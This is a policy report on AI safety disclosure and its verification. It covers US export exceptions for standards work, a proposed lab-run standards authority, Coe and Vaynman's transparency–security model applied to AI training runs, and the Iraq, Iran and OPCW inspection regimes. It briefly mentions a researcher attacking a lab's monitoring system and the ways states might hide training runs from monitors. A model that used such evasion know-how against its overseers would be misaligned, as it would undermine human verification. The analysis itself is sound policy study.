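The United States has had to decide how much its companies may reveal to a rival's engineers at standards meetings. On 16 May 2019 it added Huawei to the Entity List. Organisations on the list need a licence to receive goods or technology covered by American export rules. Sharing technical information with a foreign company can count as an export, so an American engineer might have broken the law by explaining a design at a standards meeting Huawei attended. The government then created an exception for standards work and widened it several times.

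| Date | Restricted firms covered | What American companies could share without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| **May 2019** | Huawei | What was necessary to develop 5G standards, under a temporary permit |
| **June 2020** | Huawei and 114 affiliates | Low-level technology, in a standards organisation |
| **September 2022** | All firms listed under the Entity List's main provision | Low-level technology and software, plus some encryption, if the standard was due for publication |
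| **July 2024** | Firms under the other restrictions on users too, such as military users | The same items, and now also for work on published standards, including tests of products |
| **October 2024** | The same | Some spacecraft technology and software as well |

The first versions failed because companies' lawyers were cautious. The 2020 exception applied only to Huawei, but other restricted firms attended the same meetings. American companies stopped sharing information, and standards bodies came to see the United States as a poor place to meet. One organisation told the government that its legal department would probably keep it out of any meeting where a restricted firm might be present. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, gives this account in *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations*, which introduced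 the 2024 changes.

In its explanation, the bureau wrote that the danger of giving up American leadership in standards "far outweighs" the risk of releasing low-level technology to restricted firms. It also complained that adversarial countries subsidise and coordinate their companies' work in standards bodies. American officials clearly regard these committees as a place to compete for power, but they let Huawei hear more because they cared more about shaping standards than about protecting minor secrets.

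Safety was also an argument for the exception. Companies warned that restricted firms might not share the security flaws they found if they were excluded. The bureau pointed to the International Civil Aviation Organization. American and Russian aviation authorities both help to set safety standards there, and flying would have been less safe for everyone without the Americans.

The exception doesn't cover a laboratory's most valuable information. The current text, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Patents and standards-related activity*, covers only the items in the table, which don't include AI model weights. Weights have their own control category. The Commerce Department said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule that created this category, but the category was still in the regulations in August 2026. An American company can probably discuss the layout of an incident report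 at a meeting Huawei attends, but it can't use the exception to share a frontier model.

Companies sometimes share unreleased products with each other, though in private tests rather than in committee. One comment to the bureau described "plugfests", where competing firms check that their products work together, often anonymously and before the products are announced. When two products are incompatible, the firms exchange only the information they need to find the cause. AI companies could run similar tests to check that their agents interact safely, and would have to reveal very little.

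### A standards body run by the leading laboratories

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American organisation to test the most powerful models before release. Industry would pay most of the cost, because the tests need expensive experts and a lot of computing power. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

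Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support in the administration. Gold (2026) reports in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta advised President Trump against such a body. The three companies then decided to go ahead without the government. They hope to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

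The AI authority's founders modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokers. The comparison leaves out that FINRA has power because a government agency supervises it and most brokers who deal with the public have to join. The AI authority would have no government supervisor, and its founders have not said how it would enforce its rules.

According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of the original news story, the planned authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, work out how companies should carry out their voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. Its planners have not decided whether it should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some planners doubt it has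 enough resources.

Whether an authority runs tests or only writes them matters a great deal for secrecy. SC 42 and JTC 21 write tests and never see the models. An authority that ran the tests would hold unpublished results, possibly including those of its founders' competitors. It would presumably be based in the United States, where the government could subpoena its records, as it did with the payments network SWIFT. A French or Chinese developer would have good reason to hesitate to join.

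The authority would also set the criteria for which models need evaluation. Meta and most open-source developers are not expected to be in the first round, but the rules could cover them later if their models become capable enough. So the three founders might in effect decide when a competitor must take a costly test. Some in the industry fear this would make it harder for others, especially open-source developers, to compete or influence the standards.

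Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, calls the plan a cartel. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he compares it to the credit-rating agencies. In 1975 the American financial regulator gave three agencies a special status without publishing criteria for how others could earn it. The companies whose bonds they rated paid their fees. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 crisis. Gomez leaves out that the regulator had recognised four more agencies in the meantime, but these disappeared in mergers. The comparison is still good, because the AI authority's founders would pay for the body that judges their models.

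Gomez also has a commercial interest, since Cohere competes with all three companies. He agrees that AI needs safety rules but objects to who would write them. The founders could answer much of his criticism by publishing the criteria for which models need testing, giving smaller companies and independent experts a majority on the board, and leaving the tests to someone else.

Accrediting auditors could give the authority more power than its voluntary status suggests. If a government required AI companies to use accredited auditors and accepted the authority's list, its standards would gain legal force, much as JTC 21's do. The companies would then help choose who may audit them.

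## Why does the same information serve both purposes?

Evidence that a developer is following a rule usually reveals other information too. Better disclosure forms can only partly prevent this, because a regulator needs some of the same facts a rival wants, such as the size of a training run.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) uses a mathematical model to explain why rival states rarely agree to limit their weapons. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, and rivals could save a lot of money through such agreements. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat. A state could settle that fear by letting inspectors look wherever they liked, but the paper argues that states refuse because inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also see enough to help their own side win a war. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security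 trade-off.

### A model of two rivals

The model has two states, A and B, which are in a dispute over something they could divide, such as territory or influence. B may arm, and A may monitor B. For AI, "arming" could mean secretly training a model above a limit the two states had agreed. Each round goes like this:

1. A either makes B a peaceful offer or takes costly action, such as sanctions, an attack or an arms build-up of its own.
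2. If A makes an offer, B chooses whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leads to conflict.
3. If B accepts, it chooses whether to pay for an attempt to arm. If the attempt fails, B can try again in the next round.
4. If the attempt succeeds, A learns of it at once. If it fails, A may still detect it, and has a better chance of doing so if B is open.

If B opens up to inspectors, they may notice weak points in its defences. A would then do at least as well in a conflict with B as it would have if B had stayed closed, and probably better.

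Without a deal, B stays closed and tries to arm, and A may respond with war or a build-up. Both sides could avoid these outcomes if B promised not to arm and A made more generous offers in return. The difficulty is keeping both to the bargain.

### The minimum and the maximum

A deal needs enough openness to deter B from cheating, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. The amount needed depends partly on how fast B could arm. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success and B keeps trying. If A detects 10% of failed attempts, B has about a 53% chance of arming before A catches it. If A detects half of them, B's chance falls to about 18%.

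The full requirement also takes account of what B would gain or lose. These are the symbols, in slightly simplified notation:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| **δ** | How much a state values the next round compared with this one, between 0 and 1 |
| **T** | The total value in dispute over all rounds, equal to 1 ÷ (1 − δ) |
| **k** | B's cost for one attempt to arm |
| **λ** | The chance that one attempt succeeds |
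| **τ** | The chance that A detects a failed attempt, which measures openness |
| **N** | What B can expect in total once it has armed |
| **P** | What B can expect if A catches and punishes it |
| **C** | What B can expect if there is no deal |
| **S** | The surplus from a deal: T minus what A and B together could expect if the deal collapsed |
| **W(τ)** | What A can expect from a conflict while B is open to degree τ |

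The transparency requirement is:

**δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − P) − k**

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat, meaning the expected gain from an attempt minus its cost. The left-hand side is the most B can expect to lose by cheating. B loses the surplus if A finds out, which happens if B succeeds or if A detects a failed attempt. More openness raises the left-hand side, so A can't trust B when τ is below some minimum.

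The security requirement works in the other direction. Rearranged, it is:

**W(τ) ≤ T + k/δ − λN − (1 − λ)C**

B can always leave the deal by shutting out the inspectors and starting to arm. The right-hand side is the total value minus what B could expect from leaving. If A could get more than this by starting a conflict, there wouldn't be enough value to keep both states in the deal. A's expected payoff from conflict, W(τ), rises as inspectors learn more, so there is a maximum τ above which B isn't safe.

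Any level of openness between the minimum A needs to rule out cheating and the maximum B can safely allow can support a deal. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no deal is possible. A compromise between the two would endanger B and still leave A unable to rule out cheating.

The security requirement addresses a problem of commitment. A may intend to use the inspectors' findings only to check for cheating, but it can't guarantee that it will still intend this next year, or that its next government will. Governments found new uses for SWIFT's payment records, for example. So B has to judge what A could do with the information.

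### A simplified numerical illustration

This example uses invented numbers and much simpler arithmetic than the model. Openness runs from 0, where B is closed, to 1, where A can look anywhere. Safety requires openness of at least 0.5, and A stops honouring the deal once its gain from B's openness exceeds 2.

| A's gain | Highest safe openness | Lowest useful openness | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
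| 3 × openness | 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67 | 0.5 | Yes, from 0.5 to 0.67 |
| 4 × openness | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 | 0.5 | Only at exactly 0.5 |
| 5 × openness | 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4 | 0.5 | No |

The top and bottom rows differ only in how much else A learns while checking, not in how honest or peaceful either state is. If B could cut A's gain from 5 to 3 by covering unrelated equipment during a visit, the two governments could make a deal while remaining just as suspicious of each other.

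### What follows from the model

Coe and Vaynman infer that if state A can learn enough from its own spies and satellites to verify that state B is complying, the two can make a deal without B disclosing anything. For example, the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s had no inspections, because a battleship took years to build and was almost impossible to hide.

If openness had no effect on either side's prospects in a conflict, a deal would always be possible, even if B could arm quickly and decisively. B could let in as many inspectors as A wanted at no risk to itself, and A would be no worse off militarily than without a deal. Monitoring would never have to be perfect, because B gains from the deal, so even an uncertain chance of detection could deter it from cheating.

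In the remaining cases, A needs B's cooperation and B has something to lose by giving it. A deal then depends on whether the trade-off is mild enough.

Reciprocity doesn't remove the trade-off. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can both arm and monitor, and find much the same results. Each state could shut out the other's inspectors and then exploit what its own had learned. If the trade-off is too severe for either side, the two can't reach a deal with open monitoring. So a fair exchange of reports between Washington and Beijing might still fail if one of them had much more to hide or to lose.

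### Where do AI data centres fit?

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later studied why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. They looked at two properties, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. When it is low, inspectors have to look more closely, which raises the minimum openness. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When it is high, inspectors come across more unrelated secrets, which lowers the maximum openness.

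| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **High distinguishability** | Long-range missiles in silos: the best prospects for a deal | Warships: inspections reveal a lot, but states can often check from outside |
| **Low distinguishability** | Nuclear fuel plants: inspectors must look closely, but see little else of military value | Drones and cyber weapons: inspectors must look closely and would see too much |

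In their chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Vaynman and Volpe place AI in what they call the "dead zone", where civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart and inspections could expose too much about a country's armed forces. The same algorithms can organise deliveries or coordinate a swarm of armed drones, and an inspector might need the algorithms, the training data and details of how people use the system to tell which. A nuclear inspector can visit a power station without learning much about the country's tanks or aircraft, but AI is spreading into nearly everything an army does, so inspecting it could reveal much more. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that an "IAEA for AI" would not work for the underlying models.

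Their argument is convincing for AI in general, but less so for the largest training runs. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies the same two properties to projects aiming at superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Such a project would need the largest data centres, which are hard to mistake for ordinary civilian computing, and the economy would not yet depend on an unfinished system. The paper recommends keeping training clusters away from the computers that run military AI. It also concedes that the argument would weaken if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to train with far fewer operations.

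Where a data centre belongs in the table depends on what the inspectors want to know.

| Question | Can outsiders tell? | What else would inspectors learn? |
|---|---|---|
| **Is there a large AI data centre here?** | Usually, from its size, power supply and cooling | Very little, if satellites can answer the question |
| **Did a declared run stay below the limit?** | Only with records from the operator | Spare capacity, bottlenecks, perhaps the training method |
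| **Is the model for military use?** | Often not, even with access | Possibly the developer's and the army's most valuable secrets |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that satellite images, including infrared ones, and suppliers' records could help to find undeclared sites, though they might miss an underwater data centre. Answering the question about the limit would take cooperation, but possibly not much intrusion. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that governments could check compliance with rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. The dead zone begins with the question about military use.

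Governments can also change where a data centre falls in the table. A building that does only AI work is easier to check, because inspectors can compare its power use with its declared computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building such sites, and keeping them off military bases so that inspections reveal less. There is a precedent in rocketry. In the 1960s the Americans and Soviets launched missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, for reasons other than arms control, they had put missiles in remote underground silos while space rockets still stood on open launch pads, which made the two easy to tell apart.

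Vaynman and Volpe want the leading AI states and companies to deliberately make military AI recognisable, for example with special hardware or hidden digital marks. This "AI cartel", as they call it, could apply stricter rules to non-members than to itself. That might reduce suspicion between the United States and China, but to everyone else it would look much like what critics of disclosure fear, with powerful states using a safety measure to protect their lead.

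### Can better monitoring make a deal harder?

Better monitoring technology has often helped rival states agree to limit weapons. A proposed freeze on American and Soviet missiles failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972 after satellites had improved enough for each side to count the other's missiles from space.

AI analysis extracts more information from whatever the inspected state agrees to hand over. Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) introduces the idea of demonstrable control, meaning that the inspected state can limit what the monitor collects and can see that the limit holds. A fixed camera allows fairly good control, since both sides can agree where it points and how sharp the picture is. A human inspector allows less, because the host can choose the route and even confiscate the inspector's notes, but nobody can check what the inspector remembers.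 AI allows even less. The inspected state doesn't know what the monitor's software can infer from a harmless-looking record, and the monitor can't show how the software works without giving away its own secrets. Vaynman expected AI, on balance, to make arms control agreements less likely.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, takes this further. His example is an agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance and let the other side monitor them. The agreement would not limit the size of the runs. It would give each side warning of what the other was doing. Even so, Daley thinks its problems could feed each other:

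1. A laboratory's government fears that the records will reveal more than compliance, so it hands over fewer of them.
2. With fewer records, the other side is less sure that it would notice an undeclared run.
3. Better analysis makes up for some of the missing records, but it also uncovers more secrets in the rest.
4. Politicians and security officials who dislike the agreement point to the remaining doubt and demand stricter checks.
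5. Stricter checks need more access, which makes the first government even more afraid of spying.

The inspected state also has to consider how its records might be used later, because it can't take them back even if it stops sending new ones. A list of dates and chip counts might reveal little today, but in three years better software might combine it with power bills, job advertisements and satellite images to show how a laboratory plans its research.

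The numerical illustration shows when this makes a deal impossible. In the top row, safety needs openness of 0.5, A gains 3 times openness, and the highest safe level is 0.67. New software might reduce the openness needed to catch cheating to 0.4. If it also doubles A's gain to 6 times openness, the highest safe level falls to 0.33, which is too low for a deal. If the gain rises only to 4 times openness, the highest safe level is 0.5 and a deal is still possible, though with less room than before. The outcome depends on how much the software improves the detection of cheating compared with how much it improves spying.

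Nobody has measured this for AI, and Daley doesn't claim to. The loop is a plausible danger, and the answer probably differs between methods. Software that finds undeclared data centres in satellite images needs nothing from B, so it mostly helps. Software that searches detailed records from inside a laboratory is much more worrying. Daley's main remedy is filterability, which means separating the compliance fact from everything else in a way the inspected side can check. He doubts the separation can be complete.

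His fourth step has more to do with politics than technology. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the Americans wanted seven. Scientists could say how often an earthquake might look like an underground explosion, but that didn't settle how much doubt a government should accept. The treaty the two sides signed later that year left out underground tests. An opponent of an AI deal could always describe some way of hiding a training run and call the whole agreement unverifiable.

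### Where the model fits AI badly

Coe and Vaynman wrote about states that arm themselves, whereas AI disclosure mostly concerns companies that file reports. In their model, the state that decides how open to be also suffers the consequences. An American AI company might willingly report to the European Commission while the American government worried about who else would read the report. The company and its government could easily disagree about whether reporting was worthwhile.

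Companies sometimes have good commercial reasons to accept scrutiny. Vaynman and Volpe point out that American chemical companies faced losses of up to $600 million a year if they stayed outside the treaty banning chemical weapons. An AI company might likewise accept inspections to win government contracts. But it may fear a nearby competitor more than any foreign army. A report that leaked from California's emergency office to another Californian company could do serious commercial damage without shifting the balance of power between countries.

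Another difference is that the recipient may not be a rival. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that a neutral body could in principle avoid the trade-off by inspecting everything and reporting only whether B had complied. But A would have to trust that body to report cheating, and B would have to trust it to keep spies out. A domestic regulator is in a similar position, and Chinese developers presumably worry less about the American military when they file their reports in Beijing. The danger returns if the regulator passes the report on, which the EU's rules allow under certain conditions.

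Many AI reporting rules also don't limit development. California doesn't forbid a developer to train a large model, and a developer that reports an incident hasn't necessarily broken any rule. "Cheating" here means leaving something out of a report. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that counting and capping weapons is the wrong way to think about AI, because AI is a general technology whose power depends on chips, factories and talent. That is a fair objection to some treaty proposals, but not to a rule that only requires companies to report accidents.

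Incident reports reveal a more basic problem with applying the model. Coe and Vaynman assume that opening up can't improve B's position in a conflict, since B would already have published anything that did. This is reasonable for missiles but less so for AI, because a developer may not know which of the details it keeps secret are flaws. When a METR researcher attacked Anthropic's monitoring system, the company learned about weaknesses it had missed. A safety report can therefore help the state that sends it, which makes the trade-off less severe than in the model.

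The model has no false alarms, but monitoring AI could produce many. Coe and Vaynman note that a high rate of false alarms would make deals harder, because a state could face punishment even when it had complied. Anthropic's own search for break-ins raised millions of them, so a foreign monitor with similar tools might often accuse an innocent laboratory.

The model also assumes that B can't gain much in a single round. If AI systems start to improve themselves quickly, a report every three or six months might arrive after the advantage had become decisive. Vaynman and Volpe make a similar assumption when they argue for their cartel, and say that cooperation could fail if it doesn't hold. Daley adds that a leading state that expected a small head start to become permanent would have little reason to warn anyone, while the state in second place would welcome a warning.

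The model fits best when one rival inspects another's large training runs under an agreed limit. It is of little use for understanding a company's incident report to its own government, where the main risks are leaks and later transfers of the information.

### What can a refusal or a demand prove?

In the model, B may refuse inspection because being inspected is dangerous, even when A already knows that B is arming. Real governments have refused for similar reasons. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because its stocks of some war materials had become dangerously low, and its leaders worried that France would stop believing their promise to defend it if it learned of the shortages. Iraq later blocked inspectors partly for Saddam Hussein's personal security, and American officials took this as a sign of hidden weapons.

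A refusal can still be evidence of a violation, but it is weaker evidence when the inspection would also expose valuable secrets. Suppose that 30% of laboratories are hiding a violation and that 90% of those refuse inspection. If the inspection would expose valuable secrets, perhaps 60% of the innocent laboratories refuse too, and a refusal raises the chance of a violation only from 30% to 39%. If the inspection would reveal almost nothing else, and only 10% of the innocent laboratories refuse, a refusal raises it to 79%. A developer's refusal to answer a narrow question about its safeguards is therefore more suspicious than a refusal to give access to its training code.

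The same caution applies to judging the motives of the state that asks. The National Institute for Public Policy argues that China is behind in several areas of AI and would benefit from slowing everyone else down. That may be true, but a Chinese government that was only afraid of American AI would ask for the same limits. American officials who want to know about large Chinese training runs could likewise be motivated by fear or by rivalry. A government that asks only for safety reasons still needs at least the minimum level of openness, and it can't avoid learning whatever else that openness reveals.

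A demand for much more than the minimum is more suspicious, because monitoring can deter cheating without being perfect, but even such a demand can have innocent explanations. In the early 1980s the United States proposed that inspectors be allowed to visit almost any Soviet or American missile site at almost any time. American officials later realised they couldn't accept their own proposal, because it would have given Soviet inspectors the same access to American factories.

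## What happened in earlier reporting and inspection regimes?

Both sides of the argument about AI disclosure cite older regimes that collected secrets for the sake of safety. There is strong evidence that a powerful state used one of them, the UN inspections of Iraq in the 1990s, to spy. Four others have a more mixed record, and much of what their critics allege remains unproven.

### Weapons inspections in Iraq

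After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq had to declare what it had, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), checked the declarations together with the IAEA. The Council's resolution linked the lifting of sanctions to disarmament, according to the Arms Control Association. Inspectors could enter any site, read any document and question anyone, but Iraq got no right to inspect other countries in return.

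UNSCOM's inspections in Iraq destroyed many weapons. In 1999, a UN panel chaired by the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim reviewed the inspections and reported that UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of Iraq's 819 imported long-range missiles and overseen the removal of more than 88,000 chemical munitions, some of them empty (Amorim, 1999, *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*).

UNSCOM also ran cameras at more than 300 sites. At first inspectors drove out to collect the tapes, but from March 1996 a chain of radio relays sent the pictures to Baghdad. Gellman (1999) reported in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* that the American technicians who built and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives. Hidden antennas in the relays picked up ordinary Iraqi military messages, which were valuable to American war planners but had little to do with banned weapons. The US government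 didn't tell either of the two men who led UNSCOM in those years, but the CIA told their American deputy, Charles Duelfer, according to Gellman's sources.

American officials told Gellman they had considered the danger of discrediting international arms control and decided that discovery was unlikely. But an Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed the encrypted transmissions and told Tehran. The British intercepted the agent's message and asked the Americans for an explanation but didn't get one.

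The claims about American spying are not equally well supported.

| Claim | Evidence | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| **The US gained intelligence from eavesdropping that UNSCOM's leaders knew about** | The US government confirmed it in January 1999 | Officials called the extra intelligence a by-product |
| **The US hid antennas in the camera relays** | Unnamed officials and classified documents | The State Department would neither confirm nor deny it; a former head of UNSCOM, Rolf Ekeus, found it hard to believe |
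| **CIA officers on an inspection team may have organised a coup attempt in June 1996** | A claim by Scott Ritter, a former inspector | Officials denied working with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam Hussein |
| **The US used inspection data to choose bombing targets in December 1998** | Press reports | Officials said they had never misused UNSCOM |

*'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports the denial about overthrowing Saddam. CBS News noted that Ritter did not prove everything he claimed, and the media watchdog FAIR recounts the reports about bombing targets. An exasperated White House aide told TIME that "the whole purpose of UNSCOM was to spy on Iraq." The aide was partly right, since finding hidden weapons requires some spying. But UNSCOM's mandate covered only banned weapons, and one inspector told Gellman that the UN had no interest in the troop rotations of an Iraqi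 army corps.

Iraq had several reasons for obstructing the inspectors. In the early years it was hiding weapons, and it concealed the full extent of its biological programme until 1995. Coe and Vaynman argue that its later obstruction was mainly meant to keep the regime in power. The United States was helping Saddam's opponents to plan coups, and the security office that hid the weapons programmes also protected Saddam. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to his palaces or to sites connected with that office. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. It also listened to some of the inspectors' supposedly secure telephone calls.

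The inspectors left on 16 December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years. Amorim's panel wanted the UN to employ more of the staff directly and to buy its own monitoring equipment. It said governments could give intelligence to the inspectors but should get none back, and that no one should use the system for anything outside its mandate. The Security Council adopted much of this for UNSCOM's successor. No comparable spying scandal followed, but the reforms didn't prevent a war. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, less than four months after inspections resumed, and found no stockpiles of the kind they had expected.

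The maintenance crew is the part of the Iraq case most relevant to AI. An international body that monitored data centres would need specialised equipment and people who could repair it, and both would most likely come from the United States and China. Strict rules on what inspectors may write in their reports would not stop someone from hiding an antenna in a relay, or doing the equivalent in software. The rest of the comparison is weaker. Iraq had lost a war and had to accept inspections under threat of force, while AI developers mostly send documents to their own governments. A State Department spokesman called Iraq "a unique case", and although it suited him to say so, he was largely right.

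### Nuclear safeguards and Iran

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, openly gives its members unequal duties. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep nuclear weapons because they had tested them before 1967. Every other member promises not to build any, and has to declare its nuclear material to the IAEA and accept inspections. The five accept inspections only at sites they offer. In return for accepting these terms, the other members got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of negotiations on disarmament.

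India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said in 2025 that the agency inspects Israel's Soreq research centre but not the strategic parts of its nuclear programme, according to The New Arab's *Information obtained by Iran 'seem to refer' to Israeli nuclear research site*.

Many states resent these terms, but most have stayed. More than 180 have safeguards agreements with the IAEA, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons. The most serious current breakdown is in Iran.

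IAEA staff may not disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn at work, and a state can reject individual inspectors. The agency's reports to its 35-nation board are less secure. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (Associated Press, 2026) quoted a confidential report on the day the agency circulated it.

*Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) argued that the main findings against Iran by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) came entirely from Israeli claims, and that Israel was also sabotaging Iranian sites and killing Iranian scientists. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi accepted that member states supply documents but said the agency also makes its own assessments. So the IAEA does receive intelligence from member states, and its rules allow this.

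It is much less clear whether secrets leaked. In June 2025 an unnamed Iranian intelligence source accused the IAEA of passing Iran's confidential letters and the names of nuclear scientists to Israel, according to TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran*. Iranian media then published some documents, but these did not appear to contain concrete evidence, according to Israel Hayom's *Iranian media claims first leak from documents allegedly stolen from Israel* (2025). Israel Hayom is an Israeli newspaper and hardly neutral, but the accuser has the burden of proof.

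The IAEA, for its part, accused Iran of collecting and analysing the agency's highly confidential documents, and said it had "conclusive evidence", according to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) notes that the documents included questions inspectors planned to ask. Iran called the accusation slanderous.

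On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing the next day, and the United States later joined. Iran accused the agency of providing a justification for the attack, according to Reuters' *Iran enacts law suspending cooperation with UN nuclear watchdog* (2025). The timing makes this complaint understandable, but no public evidence shows that anyone used inspectors' data to choose targets. The main enrichment plants had been public knowledge for years.

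In early July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. Any future inspection needs approval from its Supreme National Security Council. The American government called this "unacceptable".

The agency has since lost track of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month. By November 2026 they had not seen it for 17 months, and their only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and pointed out that nothing technical prevented the inspectors from returning.

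Iran replied that monitoring could not resume while the American president was threatening to bomb its nuclear sites again. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme, which would strongly tempt anyone with access to inspectors' files. Both objections are reasonable, even if Iran is also hiding something. Inspectors were due to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing began, and the IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the plant is. An Iranian general would probably want to keep its location secret, because the other plants were bombed.

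The treaty's history suggests that many states will accept unequal duties if they get something in return. An AI agreement that let today's leaders keep their most capable models while others reported every large training run would need a similar bargain, perhaps guaranteed access to chips and models. But a later government can abandon such a bargain. Under a separate 2015 deal, Iran accepted extra inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was meeting its commitments, and Iran later stopped the extra inspections.

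Uranium is a poor analogy for AI in other respects. Inspectors can weigh uranium and seal it in a container, but a thief can copy an AI model's weights and leave the original in place. An inspector who lost track of a model for a month might therefore never learn how many copies existed.

### Managed access to chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the best record of protecting secrets. It bans chemical weapons for all 193 members, with no privileged group. Companies that make or use certain chemicals declare them to their own governments, which pass the declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The OPCW gives other members the data they need to judge compliance.

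The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention worried a lot about industrial spying, because the same plant can make a pesticide, a valuable drug or an ingredient for nerve gas. In 1984 the United States proposed inspections of almost any site at short notice. In the late 1980s Britain ran practice inspections at some of its sensitive military sites to see how much access it could safely give, and found that inspectors could learn a good deal without seeing everything. By 1991 the Americans, who had their own secret programmes to protect, had retreated from their original proposal.

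In 1987, the Soviet Union and the United States agreed to eliminate their land-based intermediate-range missiles. Coe and Vaynman describe how the Americans proposed continuous access to just one Soviet missile factory after both sides had rejected nearly unlimited inspections. A sensor at the exit would show whether a missile was a banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. Both governments knew that the Soviets could still hide some violations but considered the remaining risk acceptable.

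The chemical convention turned this approach into a set of rules called managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets. During a challenge inspection, which any member can request at any site in another member's territory, the host may:

- remove sensitive papers and cover equipment
- log off computers
- restrict chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present
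- let the inspectors choose a number of buildings at random instead of entering them all
- in exceptional cases, admit only certain inspectors to a sensitive area

A host that covers an item must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that the item isn't part of a violation. Without this duty, a host could use managed access to refuse inspection.

To limit what chemical analysis reveals, inspectors can run their instruments in a "blinded" mode, in which the software compares a sample with a library of relevant chemicals and reports only the matches. A company's secret ingredient can be in the sample without appearing in the results. The host can watch the whole procedure.

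OPCW inspectors have verified the destruction of about 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, the last of which the United States destroyed in July 2023. They have also made thousands of visits to industrial plants, with no known case of a government using the visits to steal a major trade secret. In 2018, however, the Dutch government expelled four Russian military intelligence officers whom it had caught near the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into the organisation's wireless network. Russia said they had been on a routine trip.

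An inspection regime that protects secrets can still fail to catch cheating. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but its declaration was incomplete. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) later found that its air force had used sarin and chlorine, which the Syrian government denied. In 2018, a few months after the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile, Britain accused Russia of poisoning a former spy with a nerve agent. Russia denied the accusation.

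Challenge inspections were meant to deal with such suspicions, but no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Up to 108 hours can also pass between the inspectors' arrival in the country and their entry to the site, which gives the host time to protect legitimate secrets or remove evidence of a violation. The United States also made the rules less equal with a 1998 law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and bars inspectors from taking samples out of the country.

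Managed access has worked in nuclear inspections as well. In 2004 Brazil wanted to keep IAEA inspectors from seeing the design of its centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The two sides agreed that Brazil could keep panels around part of the equipment while the inspectors checked the uranium going in and out.

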